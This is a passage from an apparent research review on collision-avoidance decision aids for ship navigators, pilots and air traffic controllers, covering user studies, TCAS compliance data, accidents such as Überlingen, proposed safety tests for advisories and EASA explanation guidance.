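Ships' officers raise similar objections, but they also have to allow for other ships they can't direct. Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM), an aid made by the marine technology company Wärtsilä, suggests changes of course or speed on the assumption that the other ships will hold theirs. Nineteen Swedish navigators and nautical students tried it in a bridge simulator and then discussed it in group interviews, published in 2022. They found it easy to use and particularly valued a function that played the encounter forward to show where a manoeuvre would lead and when they could return to their route.

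The navigators liked AIM best when it confirmed what they already meant to do. If an early suggestion clashed with their plan, they tended to dismiss the aid, and some considered it potentially dangerous. If early suggestions matched their plan, the navigators seemed more tolerant of later mismatches. The controllers who watched Hawk and Falcon also carried early impressions forward, so the order in which people see good and bad suggestions may affect how they treat an unfamiliar one. Designers could start with familiar advice, but users might then be less alert to a bad suggestion.

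All the navigators agreed that an algorithm could not have *seamanship*. They defined the word differently, but for most it included an overview of the situation and of how one's own actions affect other ships. AIM analysed only the encounters between the user's ship and each of the others, so it could suggest a turn that cleared one ship but created a problem for two others. A designer could add a calculation of these effects. It is harder to know what the other officers intend, and several navigators wanted ships to exchange their planned routes.

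Other ships' intentions also mattered in a study by Jose and colleagues, which used comparisons with other routes to explain manoeuvres to four officers. Three of them declined one proposal because they wanted to call the other ships. The simulated ships moved in straight lines and could not answer, so the study can't show whether declining was the better decision.

Jose and colleagues conclude that such comparisons are highly valuable in encounters with several ships. Their evidence is mainly a few remarks, such as one officer's comment that the comparisons could be useful in these encounters and could shorten reaction times.

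The evidence that explanations add to mental workload is also indirect. The researchers asked officers how the explanations affected their ability to react quickly, and inferred from the answers that reading the explanations took effort. The officers could pause and rewind the recordings, so they never had to read under time pressure. The experiment with 34 navigators described earlier did measure mental workload, and the amount of information about the software's reasoning made no difference to it. Both results may be right, since comparing three routes and choosing one is a different task from following what the software is doing.

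The officers had firm views about which alternatives were worth comparing. One said the lower-speed alternatives were unnecessary because "it is rare to reduce speed during avoidance maneuvers". This officer wouldn't have asked why the ship shouldn't slow down. If the software had proposed slowing down, though, the officer would have needed a comparison with the usual turn.

Three of the four participants wanted to choose the alternative themselves. Designers would then not have to guess what an officer has in mind, but the officer would need time to choose. Participants also asked for alternatives that differed in how close the ships would pass and how soon. Those would help an officer who agrees with the type of manoeuvre but wants a wider margin.

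The usefulness of comparisons may also depend on the type of ship. The simulated vessel was an 8-metre boat capable of 34 knots, which can recover quickly from a poor choice. One officer thought comparisons would be more useful on a large ship, where each manoeuvre takes longer and is harder to undo.

### A survey of 66 seafarers

Four officers are too few to represent a profession, so a larger survey is useful even if its questions are simpler. *From Sea to System* (Jirak, Maes and colleagues, 2025) presents the design of one, and *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it, and about half of these were captains or officers of the watch.

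Participants imagined being a ship's master who arrived on the bridge after the officer of the watch had called them late. They looked at chart and traffic images and described what they would do. They then saw the same situation with the decision of a "maritime assistant" and scores for how much speed and rudder had influenced that decision. One scenario was a clear encounter with a single correct procedure. The other was more ambiguous, with four other vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy close by.

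The participants mostly disagreed that the assistant had changed what they intended to do. They had little reason to change their plans, because the assistant was always right and their own answers generally matched the expected ones. To test whether advice can change an experienced officer's mind, the researchers would have needed cases where the officer's first answer was wrong or where the assistant proposed a sound but unusual manoeuvre.

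The survey can't separate the effect of explanation from that of advice either, because the decision and the scores appeared together. Participants said they had little difficulty understanding the output, but the explanation consisted of only two scores, which should be easy to understand. Neither score showed what was wrong with another course of action.

The participants were cautious about trusting the assistant. They tended to disagree that it was deceptive or unreliable, but were neutral about positive statements, such as being able to rely on it. Their trust was about the same in the clear and crowded scenarios. It did not differ significantly by age or time at sea, so the survey doesn't support the idea that older officers distrust such software more. However, with 10 to 19 people in each age group, the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference.

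In written comments, participants worried about faulty sensors and false satellite positions, and doubted whether the assistant could handle a chain of encounters in which each manoeuvre affects the next. One thought officers could use the time it saved to consider outside factors the assistant had no information about. Others expected that officers would stop thinking for themselves.

Participants disagreed about how the assistant would affect junior officers. One expected it to give them confidence in choosing the safest action. Another feared that they would no longer learn to judge traffic on their own, a skill officers need to tell whether an unfamiliar manoeuvre is sound or dangerous.

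## Cockpit collision avoidance: operational records and accidents

Unlike the seafarers in that survey, who were free to ignore the assistant, a pilot who receives an RA is supposed to obey it within seconds, even if a controller has just ordered something else. The pilot gets almost no explanation. Airlines have used the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which issues RAs, since the 1990s. Its records show how pilots respond to a manoeuvre chosen by a machine in everyday flying, while most of the evidence on controllers comes from simulators.

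### How TCAS chooses a manoeuvre

International rules require TCAS on aircraft with more than 19 seats or heavier than 5,700 kg. It works independently of air traffic control and tracks other aircraft through their transponders. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe a simplified version of its logic:

1. **Detect the threat.** TCAS projects both aircraft forward at constant velocity. If the time to the CPA and the predicted miss distance fall below set limits, it first issues a *traffic alert*, which prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues an RA.
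2. **Choose up or down.** TCAS calculates where a standard climb and a standard descent would lead, and picks the one that leaves more vertical distance at the CPA.
3. **Choose the strength.** It then picks the mildest command in that direction that leaves enough room. If the aircraft need 400 feet and "do not climb" would leave less, it might order a descent at 1,500 feet per minute, but not one at 2,500 if the gentler descent is enough.

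When both aircraft have TCAS, the system on the aircraft with the lower transponder address selects its manoeuvre first. Suppose aircraft A and B are in an unresolved conflict and A has the lower address. If A's system selects a climb, it sends B's system the message "Do Not Climb", and B's system must select a downward command.

The pilots don't hear this exchange. According to the National Research Council, the display marks one vertical speed to aim for and another to avoid, while a voice says "climb, climb, climb". A small map shows nearby traffic. The crew aren't told how close the aircraft would otherwise pass, or why they should go up rather than down.

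TCAS assumes that the pilot will start to respond after five seconds. For a changed RA, the standard allows only 2.5 seconds, according to *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool*, a page in the online aviation safety library SKYbrary. The expected acceleration is a quarter of gravity, or slightly more if the new command is urgent.

A delayed response reduces the vertical separation gained by the CPA. If A is level and 25 seconds from the CPA, its pilot gains about 460 feet by responding on time and climbing at 1,500 feet per minute, but only about 335 feet after taking ten seconds to respond. If B's crew follow their own command on time, they add another 460 feet. Katz and colleagues cite estimates that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about eight if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and both crews respond.

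### Why an RA overrides the controller

Pilots must follow a resolution advisory (RA) at once, even if it contradicts their clearance, as the Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025) explains. The main reason is that the two aircraft's RAs are coordinated. A controller who orders one aircraft to descend may be sending it the same way as the other, and may not know about either RA until a pilot reports it. IATA, the airlines' association, therefore advises crews to inform the controller immediately if an RA takes them off their clearance, and to return to their assigned level after the conflict.

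In 2002, a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany after the Russian crew obeyed the controller instead of their TCAS. According to Bloomberg, the controller told them to descend while their TCAS advisory was to climb. The DHL crew were also descending, following their own TCAS advisory. All 71 people on board the two aircraft were killed.

The RAs would have moved the aircraft apart if the Russian crew had climbed, and the controller's instruction to descend might also have done so if the DHL jet had stayed level. Instead, the Russian crew followed the controller and the DHL crew followed their RA, so both aircraft descended. Katz and colleagues add that TCAS's fixed assumptions contributed, because its logic can perform badly when a pilot behaves very differently from its predictions.

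This accident shows that a coordinated manoeuvre can increase the danger when only one side follows it. It also supports the rule that *AIRHILT* (2025) draws from it, that RAs take precedence. But a single accident can't show how often pilots follow the controller instead of the machine, or why this crew did. They may have trusted a person more, thought that the rules favoured the controller, or already begun the descent. The accident also can't show whether an explanation would have helped. "Other aircraft descending" would have been the most useful information, but the crew would have had to take it in while a controller was telling them to descend.

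A similar incident in the FAA's *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2022) makes it less likely that Überlingen was a freak event. A Boeing 737 and an ATR 72 were approaching head-on at the same level in cloud, and a busy controller told the 737 to descend, but too late. TCAS then issued RAs for the 737 to climb and the ATR to descend. The ATR's pilot reported the RA to descend, but the controller had no time to use this information and repeated the instruction to the 737. The 737 descended, and the ATR's pilot had to descend faster.

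### How often do pilots follow RAs?

The largest set of published figures comes from Europe. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used messages that aircraft send to ground radar when an RA occurs. The data covered more than nine million flight hours over twelve months and showed about one initial RA for every 7,000 hours. They examined the 1,176 RAs that lasted at least eight seconds, but couldn't assess 144 of these because the messages lacked a required vertical speed.

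They measured compliance in two ways. Method A checks whether the aircraft has reached the required vertical speed by a fixed time. It has no separate category for pilots who don't respond to an RA, so it can classify them as responding too weakly or, if the aircraft keeps climbing after a command to level off, as responding in the opposite direction. Method B allows five seconds for the pilot to react and then checks whether the vertical speed has changed as much as a normal acceleration would allow.

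| Response | Method A, after 8 seconds | Method B, after 8 seconds | Method B, after 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% | 28% |
| None | No such category | 9% | 6% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 4% | 4% | 11% |

These results can mislead when quoted without the method that produced them. IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, reported that 34 percent of pilots had manoeuvred in the opposite direction, but most of them probably hadn't. If a pilot climbing at 2,100 feet per minute gets a TCAS instruction to level off, reacts after five seconds and levels off at the expected rate, the aircraft will still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute eight seconds after the instruction. Method A can count this as an opposite response, while Method B counts it as following the instruction. Michalski and Drozdowski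 themselves suspect that Method A finds too many opposite responses, and its figure halves to 17 percent when responses are assessed after 12 seconds.

Method B's overall percentages leave out 135 of the RAs to level off. Adding them back from the breakdown by vertical speed lowers the eight-second figure of 55 percent by only half a percentage point.

Lateness explains much of the weak compliance with commands to level off. Of the 177 pilots who had responded too weakly after eight seconds, 78 were following the RA four seconds later. Lateness explains much less of the weak compliance with commands to climb or descend. Of 66 pilots who had responded too weakly and whose RA was still active, only six had caught up by 12 seconds. Pilots properly followed no more than about a third of these RAs, by either method and at every time measured.

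The weakest responses came from aircraft in level flight. Of 38 that received a command to climb or descend, 24 showed no response after eight seconds and only two were following it. Following an RA from level flight requires the biggest change from what the crew are doing, since they have to leave a level the controller assigned. But radar measures vertical speed with a delay, which may hide a manoeuvre that has just begun. An aircraft that is already climbing is also closer to complying with an order to climb.

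The records give some sign that compliance matters for safety. In close encounters, aircraft whose pilots followed a command to descend passed an average of 407 feet above or below the other aircraft (only four cases), compared with 60 feet for those that did the opposite (only two cases). Michalski and Drozdowski also found that pilots mishandled more than half of the RAs that strengthened or reversed an earlier one. These RAs matter most because the first manoeuvre isn't working.

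### The reasons pilots give

Radar can't show why a pilot didn't follow a resolution advisory (RA). EUROCONTROL and IATA asked pilots in a voluntary survey covering the five years to 2017, and received about 3,800 responses. Earlier estimates of the share of RAs that pilots didn't follow had ranged from 1 to 35 percent, according to SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey*.

A EUROCONTROL summary puts the share at about 11 percent. *TCAS RA Not Followed*, a EUROCONTROL infographic on the same survey, gives 15 percent, perhaps because it counts pilots instead of RAs. The lower figure is close to the 10 percent of RAs that had no response or an opposite one under Method B. If the two figures measure the same behaviour, most of the other poor responses came from pilots who meant to comply but did so slowly or too gently.

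Pilots most often didn't follow an RA because they could see what they took to be the other aircraft. This accounted for 45 percent of all cases in the infographic, and more than 70 percent of those without a valid reason in the summary. A pilot who can see the traffic has information that TCAS lacks, but may be looking at the wrong aircraft or misjudging where it is going. International rules therefore don't accept a sighting as an excuse. NBAA (2012), the US business aviation association, reported that American guidance at the time did accept one, provided the pilot had definitely seen the other aircraft.

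Sightings can't fully explain the poor compliance, because Michalski and Drozdowski also found it at high altitude, where aircraft fly faster and pilots should find it harder to see each other. Above 29,000 feet, 72 percent of responses to a command to climb were too weak by Method A.

Many RAs also seem unnecessary to the crew. Most of those in the radar data were commands to level off. *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) explains that these often occur when one aircraft is climbing quickly towards its assigned level and another is flying 1,000 feet above that level. TCAS predicts a collision because it has no information that the first aircraft is about to level off. The pilot, who expects to level off, may wait until the aircraft reaches the assigned level. This resembles the altitude problem with the FAA's tool for controllers, where the software also lacked a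 fact that the professionals took for granted.

Pilots raised similar problems soon after TCAS entered service. The National Research Council reported in 1998 that pilots ignored or incorrectly followed 30 to 50 percent of RAs. It considered mistrust caused by false and unnecessary alerts the most serious issue. Only a minority of the pilots who ignored an RA were obeying a controller. In Pritchett and Hansman's simulator study of parallel approaches, pilots often disregarded RAs because they judged danger by distance, while TCAS used time. A better explanation of the system's logic might have changed how they judged danger.

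Other pilots overreacted. Pilots typically climbed or descended about 600 feet when the manual recommended 300, and some went more than 1,000 feet and entered another aircraft's level. Controllers complained about the extra work, particularly since pilots didn't always report what they were doing. A climb or descent is also hard to notice on a radar screen, where it appears only as changing digits in the aircraft's label. Some pilots had begun using the traffic map to space themselves from other aircraft, which was the controller's job.

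### ACAS X: an optimised table behind familiar commands

Engineers found TCAS hard to improve because a change to one of its many rules could affect alerts in situations they hadn't considered. Its successor, ACAS X, replaces the rules with a table of numbers that a computer calculates in advance.

In the version for airliners, ACAS Xa, each entry describes a situation by five quantities: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they are too close horizontally, and the previous RA. For every situation *s* and possible command *a*, the table stores the expected total reward:

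Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

Here *r* is the immediate reward, usually a penalty. *P* is the probability that the situation will change from *s* to *s′*, and the sum covers every situation that might follow. The maximum is over the next commands *a′*. The computer starts at the moment of possible collision, where the outcome is known, and works backwards one step at a time. The probabilities allow for unexpected manoeuvres by the other aircraft and slow responses by pilots. In flight, the sensors can't establish the exact situation, so ACAS X averages the table's values over the likely situations and picks the command with the highest average.

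The penalties are where the designers take account of what pilots will tolerate. A collision carries a very large penalty. Issuing an RA carries a small one, as does strengthening or reversing it. With invented numbers, let a collision cost 10,000 points and an RA 100:

| Chance of collision without an RA | Chance with one | Cost of silence | Cost of an RA | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | 200 | 20 + 100 = 120 | RA |
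| 0.5% | 0.05% | 50 | 5 + 100 = 105 | Silence |

If the designers doubled the penalty for an RA to 200, ACAS X would not issue one in the first case either. This would reduce unnecessary alerts but raise the risk of collision in that encounter. Fewer false alarms could still make flying safer overall if pilots then took the remaining RAs more seriously, but the table can represent pilots' responses only through an assumed delay.

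The penalties also produce behaviour that might puzzle a pilot. When two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude but still some way apart, ACAS X may wait, because it will soon be clearer which one will end up higher. The system applies further penalties during flight, for example to prevent commands to descend near the ground.

The calculation is new, but pilots hear the same set of vertical commands as before. This makes the change easier to introduce, and pilots don't have to understand the table to fly what it recommends. But the new logic can't help much if pilots fly its commands badly. Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues (2026), in *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems*, cite simulations in which differences between pilots mattered more than the difference between TCAS and ACAS Xa.

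The absence of an RA can also need explaining. TCAS suppresses RAs close to the ground, where they could disrupt a landing. In the 2025 collision between an airliner and an army helicopter in Washington, the airliner's TCAS worked as designed but couldn't issue an RA because of this restriction, according to *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, a summary by the US accident investigators, the NTSB.

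Rorie and Sadler (2026), in *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop*, discussed lower limits for ACAS Xa with 12 pilots. The pilots said that an RA which disappears as the aircraft descends past the limit gives the impression that the danger has passed, and that it isn't obvious when the system can no longer issue RAs. All 12 wanted lower limits, provided these didn't cause many more unnecessary alerts. One concern was that losing trust in the system would be "a disaster".

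All 12 also said they would have followed every RA in the scenarios. The radar data suggest such answers do not reliably predict what pilots do. Rorie and Sadler used only genuine threats, and the pilots knew the sessions were a response to the Washington crash.

### Should a remote pilot get a route or a set of blocked headings?

Pilots who fly drones from the ground may have more time and more choices. ACAS Xu, the version for large drones, can give last-moment commands to prevent a collision, but earlier, it also marks headings and vertical speeds to avoid. Its horizontal display resembles the ring of headings that controllers used in the replay experiments.

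Stroeve and colleagues compared this display with an experimental system that proposes a complete route. They showed nine professional remote pilots videos of two encounters. One had the same geometry as A and B, with the pilot's drone in A's place.

The simulated pilot using ACAS Xu always turned towards the nearest free heading, which took the drone left, towards a path ahead of the other drone. Each time the blocked area shrank, the drone turned back towards its course, met the blocked area again and turned away. It eventually passed in front, 1.0 nautical mile from the other drone. In the second encounter, where the tracks met at 45 degrees, it never got past and ended up flying alongside. The route system turned the drone right early and took it behind the other drone in both encounters, with 1.3 miles between them.

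Eight of the nine preferred the route, and the ninth had no preference. They rated the route higher for competence and trust. They found it mostly clear how both systems had arrived at their guidance, but often couldn't see how the blocked headings would get them safely past the other drone. They identified the tracks the two aircraft had flown about equally well with either system, choosing the right picture 78 percent of the time with ACAS Xu and 81 percent with the route.

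This seems to be some evidence for giving people a solution instead of showing them the constraints, though the route system also knew where both drones intended to go, which ACAS Xu did not. The videos also showed a simulated pilot using the blocked headings poorly, and several participants said they would have turned right. A person free to choose might have done much better with the same display. The researchers, some of whom work at the institute that developed the route system, note that ACAS Xu could do better in other encounters. One participant suggested drawing the route on top of the blocked headings, much as MAHALO did for controllers.

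Guidance that combines turns with climbs or descents is harder to design. ACAS Xu can issue horizontal and vertical commands together, but its designers optimised the two separately because the joint problem was too large, so the combination isn't necessarily the best manoeuvre. Turns are also harder to coordinate than climbs and descents. Two aircraft can always separate vertically if one climbs and the other descends, but the best pair of turns depends on how they meet. They should turn the same way if they meet head-on, and in opposite directions if one is overtaking the other. When their tracks cross, the best pair of turns is less clear. Stroeve and colleagues tested only turns. The airline pilots who spoke to Rorie and Sadler had mixed views on adding horizontal RAs.

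### Can training and authority replace an explanation?

Training seems to improve pilots' compliance more than a better display does. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, tested several remedies for poor compliance. Changing the traffic display had no significant effect, but a training programme improved compliance. Automating the response to the advisory increased the number of runs with full compliance, but greatly reduced the share of time in compliance during a *crossing climb*, in which the aircraft climbs through the other aircraft's altitude. This is probably the strangest command a crew can receive, and pilots may have intervened.

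Pilots get little practice at crossing manoeuvres, which training covers only about 30 percent of the time, according to SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey*. EUROCONTROL's infographic recommends realistic simulator sessions in which pilots don't know that a resolution advisory (RA) is coming, and reports that pilots who have had such sessions are less likely to disregard an RA. Since the survey was voluntary, some of that difference may come from the kind of airline that offers such training.

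Some explanation can also come before the command. After the Washington collision, the NTSB recommended that spoken traffic alerts give the other aircraft's direction, distance and relative altitude, and whether it is climbing or descending. The crew would then know part of the reason for an RA before they had to act on it.

Pilots are obliged to follow RAs, but the obligation does not ensure compliance. Even by the more lenient measure, they flew only 55 percent of RAs correctly. The rule is still useful because pilots know in advance whom to obey when there is no time to decide. Its drawbacks are tolerable because RAs are rare, have only one purpose, and usually move an aircraft by a few hundred feet for less than a minute.

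Advisories to controllers differ in most of these respects. They would arrive many times in a shift, and several safe solutions would usually be available. The controller may know about a local rule or an agreement with the next sector that makes the software's choice a bad one. In the American simulations, controllers took roughly 13 to 18 seconds to judge advisories they found acceptable. Pilots can respond to an RA in five seconds because nobody expects them to judge it. A controller who had to obey an advisory that quickly would no longer be deciding how to separate the aircraft.

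A small vocabulary is easier to transfer but solves less of the problem. "Reduce speed to 430 knots" is an ordinary instruction that any controller can give and any pilot can understand, but using it on a cruising aircraft when a turn would do is unfamiliar.

Training is the most promising part of cockpit collision avoidance to borrow for controllers, though its aim would have to change. Pilots practise responding to a resolution advisory (RA) without debating it, but controllers would need to practise recognising when an unusual advisory is good. Some of the advisories in their training should therefore be bad.

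A ground tool could perhaps give binding commands in the last minute or two, when a controller has little time to compare options. But TCAS may also issue resolution advisories (RAs) then, and the two systems could give the same aircraft different instructions. Designers would have to stop the ground commands before RAs begin, or connect the systems so that they follow the same plan.

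## Tests of whether an option can be acted on safely

Researchers usually report how many of a tool's advisories people accept, but the acceptance rate makes a poor pass mark. Suppose a tool gives two controllers 100 advisories each, 10 of them wrong, and each controller accepts 80:

| | Controller 1 | Controller 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound advisories accepted | 72 of 90 | 80 of 90 |
| Wrong advisories accepted | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
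| Acceptance rate | 80% | 80% |

The first controller accepts four in five advisories whether they are right or wrong. The second catches every error. In general,

acceptance rate = (1 − w)h + wf

where w is the share of advisories that are wrong, h the share of sound ones that the controller accepts, and f the share of wrong ones that the controller accepts. Nobody can work out h and f from the acceptance rate alone, and safety depends mostly on f.

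A designer can raise the acceptance rate without improving safety, for example by dropping every unusual manoeuvre or by letting advisories take effect unless the controller objects. A refusal may also do no harm, as when a controller rejects a sound speed reduction and chooses an equally sound turn.

Five other tests come closer to measuring whether someone can safely act on an option. The thresholds below are suggestions, and a designer would have to settle the final values with the regulator.

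| Test | Measure | Pass condition | Has anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local rules and practice | Breaches of written rules, and objections from local controllers | No breach in 3,000 proposals, and no more objections than to colleagues' solutions | In part, by Project Bluebird. The comparison with colleagues is a proposal |
| Delay | Latest start that still keeps the separation minimum | Later than nearly all controllers and crews need | Only in simulations without controllers |
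| Comprehension in time | Correct answers to factual questions | 95% correct on safety, and better answers than without the explanation | In part. A deadline set by the traffic is a proposal |
| Wrong advisories | Share of wrong ones accepted | Below 2.5%, without many more refusals of sound ones | With students, but not with controllers |
| Tool failure | Time to notice, and losses of separation | No losses, at the highest traffic the tool allows | In the TAPAS trial, without detailed results |

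### Does it follow local rules and practice?

To test whether proposals follow written rules, the designer replays recorded traffic from the sector where controllers will use the tool and checks every proposal against the rules on flight levels, agreements with neighbouring sectors and restricted airspace. This check would have caught the FAA tool's suggestions of altitudes that were wrong for the direction of flight. If n independent proposals contain no breach, the true breach rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, so 3,000 proposals without a breach put it below about one in 1,000. The traffic should come from many days, because proposals from the same afternoon tend to resemble one another.

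Checking solutions against unwritten practice requires controllers who work the sector. The designer could show them a shuffled, unlabelled set of solutions, half from the software and half used by their colleagues in the same traffic. The controllers would then say which ones they would refuse to issue, and why. A fair standard is that they reject the software's solutions no more often than their colleagues'. Requiring no rejections would be unrealistic, since the Shannon controllers rejected 43 percent of their colleagues' solutions.

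Project Bluebird has come closest to testing working software this way. Carvell and colleagues adapted the basic course that NATS gives its trainee controllers, which takes five months and includes about 30 simulator exercises in an invented sector called Medway. UK law sets the training requirements for the course, and practical exercises assess 39 of the course's objectives. After 15 workshops with controllers and instructors, the researchers kept most of the objectives on safety, controlling and planning, and some on coordination with other sectors. They did not grade radio communication or human factors.

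Each program ran the sector alone in three 30-minute exercises that the project had deliberately kept out of development. An instructor watched each run, graded every competency on a four-level scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and wrote a report giving reasons. A certified assessor then considered the reports together and rated each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must be rated satisfactory in every competency to pass.

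| Program and date | Rated satisfactory | Rated unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

Hawk still failed on safety in August, although no aircraft lost separation. The assessor counted one unsafe clearance and six failures to *ensure* separation. Trainees learn to ensure separation by giving instructions that keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more and the wind or the pilots' reactions differ from what was expected. For example, the six-degree turn for aircraft A leaves 5.9 miles if B holds 480 knots, but a headwind that slows B by 10 knots brings the gap below 5. A program that counted only losses of separation would usually score this turn as a success, but an instructor might well not.

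The written reports seem to have been more useful to the developers than the grades. In January, the assessor noted three cases in which aircraft controlled by Hawk had missed their agreed exit levels. The developers changed the program, and in August every aircraft reached its level. But the researchers appear to have used the same three exercises both times, so part of the improvement may be specific to those exercises. Falcon did better on coordination in January because its designers had made the exit conditions a constraint in the optimisation.

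To check whether instructors agree on grades like these, at least seven of them independently scored each of 19 runs, some performed by trainees and others by programs. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.64, far above what shuffled scores produced. The measure runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement. The instructors were about as consistent when grading programs as when grading trainees.

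The assessment did not test everything an advisory tool needs. It did not check whether programs used the correct levels for eastbound and westbound flights, so a program could pass and still repeat the mistake of the FAA's tool. Medway is an invented sector, so it is suitable for testing general technique but not the customs of a real sector. The programs also issued their own instructions, so nobody had to read a proposal and decide whether to use it.

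### Will it still work after a delay?

To run the delay test, the designer takes each proposal, starts it progressively later in a simulator and records when it stops keeping the minimum. For aircraft on an exact collision course, like A and B, a formula gives the answer. The distance between them shrinks steadily while its direction stays the same, so the passing distance a manoeuvre can achieve shrinks in proportion to the time remaining:

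d(t) = d₀(1 − t/T)

Here d₀ is the passing distance if the manoeuvre starts at once, t is the delay and T is the time to collision, ten minutes in this case. If S is the separation minimum, the latest safe start is

t = T(1 − S/d₀)

| Change to aircraft A | Started at once | After 1 minute | After 2 minutes | After 5 minutes | Latest safe start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change of velocity | 5.0 miles | 4.5 miles | 4.0 miles | 2.5 miles | Immediately |
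| Turn right 6 degrees | 5.9 miles | 5.3 miles | 4.7 miles | 3.0 miles | 93 seconds |
| Slow to 432 knots | 5.9 miles | 5.4 miles | 4.8 miles | 3.0 miles | 95 seconds |
| Turn right 15 degrees | 14.8 miles | 13.3 miles | 11.8 miles | 7.4 miles | 6 minutes 37 seconds |

Some algorithms are designed to find the smallest change of velocity that avoids a collision. That change is no longer enough after even the short delay of reading it, so the designer would have to add a margin before showing it to a controller.

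The slow-down passes only if people start it soon enough. After the American trials of the early 1990s, researchers suggested allowing 49 seconds between an advisory and the start of the manoeuvre. A also needs time to lose 48 knots. If it slowed at a steady rate over a minute, the effect would be the same as an instant change 30 seconds after the start. The total delay is then 79 seconds, which leaves 5.2 miles between the aircraft. The slow-down therefore passes with 16 seconds to spare, provided the wind forecast is right.

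The 15-degree turn passes easily, but takes A 21 miles off its route. A tool could therefore do well on this test by always proposing large turns, which controllers would have good reason to refuse. The designer should report how far each proposal takes the aircraft off its route alongside the proposal's latest safe start, and make the tool withdraw expired advisories.

An algorithm can allow for delay while searching, instead of checking proposals for it afterwards. The method in *Conflict Detection and Resolution Considering Human–Machine and Air–Ground Interaction* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reserves 2.76 seconds for the controller to decide and 17.74 seconds for each of two radio messages, one to turn the aircraft off its route and one to send it back. These periods can't overlap, because a controller can't talk to two crews at once or decide about one flight while instructing another.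 The program then looks for a route that fits the gaps in the controller's schedule.

The program also ranks routes higher if they leave room for error. It lays a 5-mile grid over the airspace and counts how many cells the second turning point could shift in every direction without causing a conflict. It weighs this number against the delay to the flight. It predicts the traffic again every five seconds, allowing for pilots who turned early or late, and adjusts its proposals.

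Chen and colleagues tested the method on simulated traffic flying at a single level through a square of airspace 100 miles wide. The method resolved every conflict at 60 flights an hour, which they describe as twice the highest density seen in practice. At 160 flights an hour, its success rate was up to 24.3 percent lower than that of a version that reserved no time for the controller. They conclude that methods which ignore the controller's time may perform much worse in practice than in theory.

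The version without reserved time scored well because the simulation carried out its proposals exactly on schedule, so the comparison doesn't show how it would do in practice. To find that out, the researchers would have to delay the proposals and count the failures. The 24.3 percent measures how many options are lost by planning for delay. The designers of the American tool also lost options when they allowed controllers more time.

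The reserved decision time is also probably too short. It comes from a study of how quickly controllers react, and reviewing an unfamiliar route is likely to take longer. Even the Shannon controllers took longer than the reserved time, on average, to accept their own solutions. The simulation drew decision times at random and had no human controllers. The reserved periods already filled up to 79.8 percent of the simulated controller's time, so a more realistic allowance would leave the program far fewer gaps to work with.

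### Can the controller understand it in time?

The controller must also understand an advisory by the latest safe start. For the slow-down, 95 seconds less 18 for the radio message and 30 for losing speed leaves 47 seconds. A busy controller can't spend all of that on two aircraft, so a designer might allow 15 seconds for understanding the advisory.

The test itself borrows from the experiments with navigators that stopped a simulation to ask questions. The controller sees the traffic and the advisory for 15 seconds, the screen goes blank, and the researcher asks:

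- Which aircraft makes the manoeuvre necessary?
- How close will the two pass if A slows down, and if it doesn't?
- By when does A have to start?
- What does slowing down do better than the usual turn?

The first three questions concern safety, and nearly everyone should get them right. The last tests whether the controller knows the reason for the unfamiliar choice, which most of the experiments on controllers did not test. A second group answers the same questions but sees only the proposal on the screen, without the explanation. If this group answers as well as the first, the explanation has only given controllers more to read. These answers should replace the self-ratings of understanding that MAHALO relied on.

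Many explanation methods have not yet been tested this way. Mehmeti and colleagues concluded from their own bar charts that their program moved smoothly from avoiding a no-fly zone to heading for its target. They report no test of the charts with controllers, so it is unknown whether a controller would draw the same conclusion or could do so in 15 seconds.

### What European regulators ask of an explanation

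The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still drafting its rules on AI. Its most recent document is the proposed third issue of its concept paper, released in June with comments due by 12 August (EASA, 2026). It extends the earlier guidance to techniques including reinforcement learning, and to systems that work with little or no human involvement. In November 2025, EASA had already requested comments on a formal proposal for detailed specifications, written in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes that proposal as the first of two stages.

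The June paper separates explanations for the people who use a system from those for engineers, certifiers and accident investigators, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on its opening chapters. Users should get the right information, at the right level of detail and the right moment. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) asks designers to tell users what a system is for, what it assumes, what its outputs mean and where its limits lie, and to explain as much as is "fit for the safety and operational context". EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself, and suggests that authorities ask whether the human's expected role is realistic.

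The second issue, from 2024, breaks this down further, although EASA says it is not yet definitive or detailed guidance. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, list the parts that apply to air traffic control. An explanation should cover the system's goals, its usual way of reasoning, the context of the decision, the trade-offs the system made and the sources it used. It should also be valid and suit the user's expertise and the time available.

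Designers can measure a good deal of this, but words such as "right" and "fit" leave the pass mark open:

| What EASA asks for | How to measure it | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Right level of detail | Compare answers to factual questions with more and less detail on the screen | Which questions matter |
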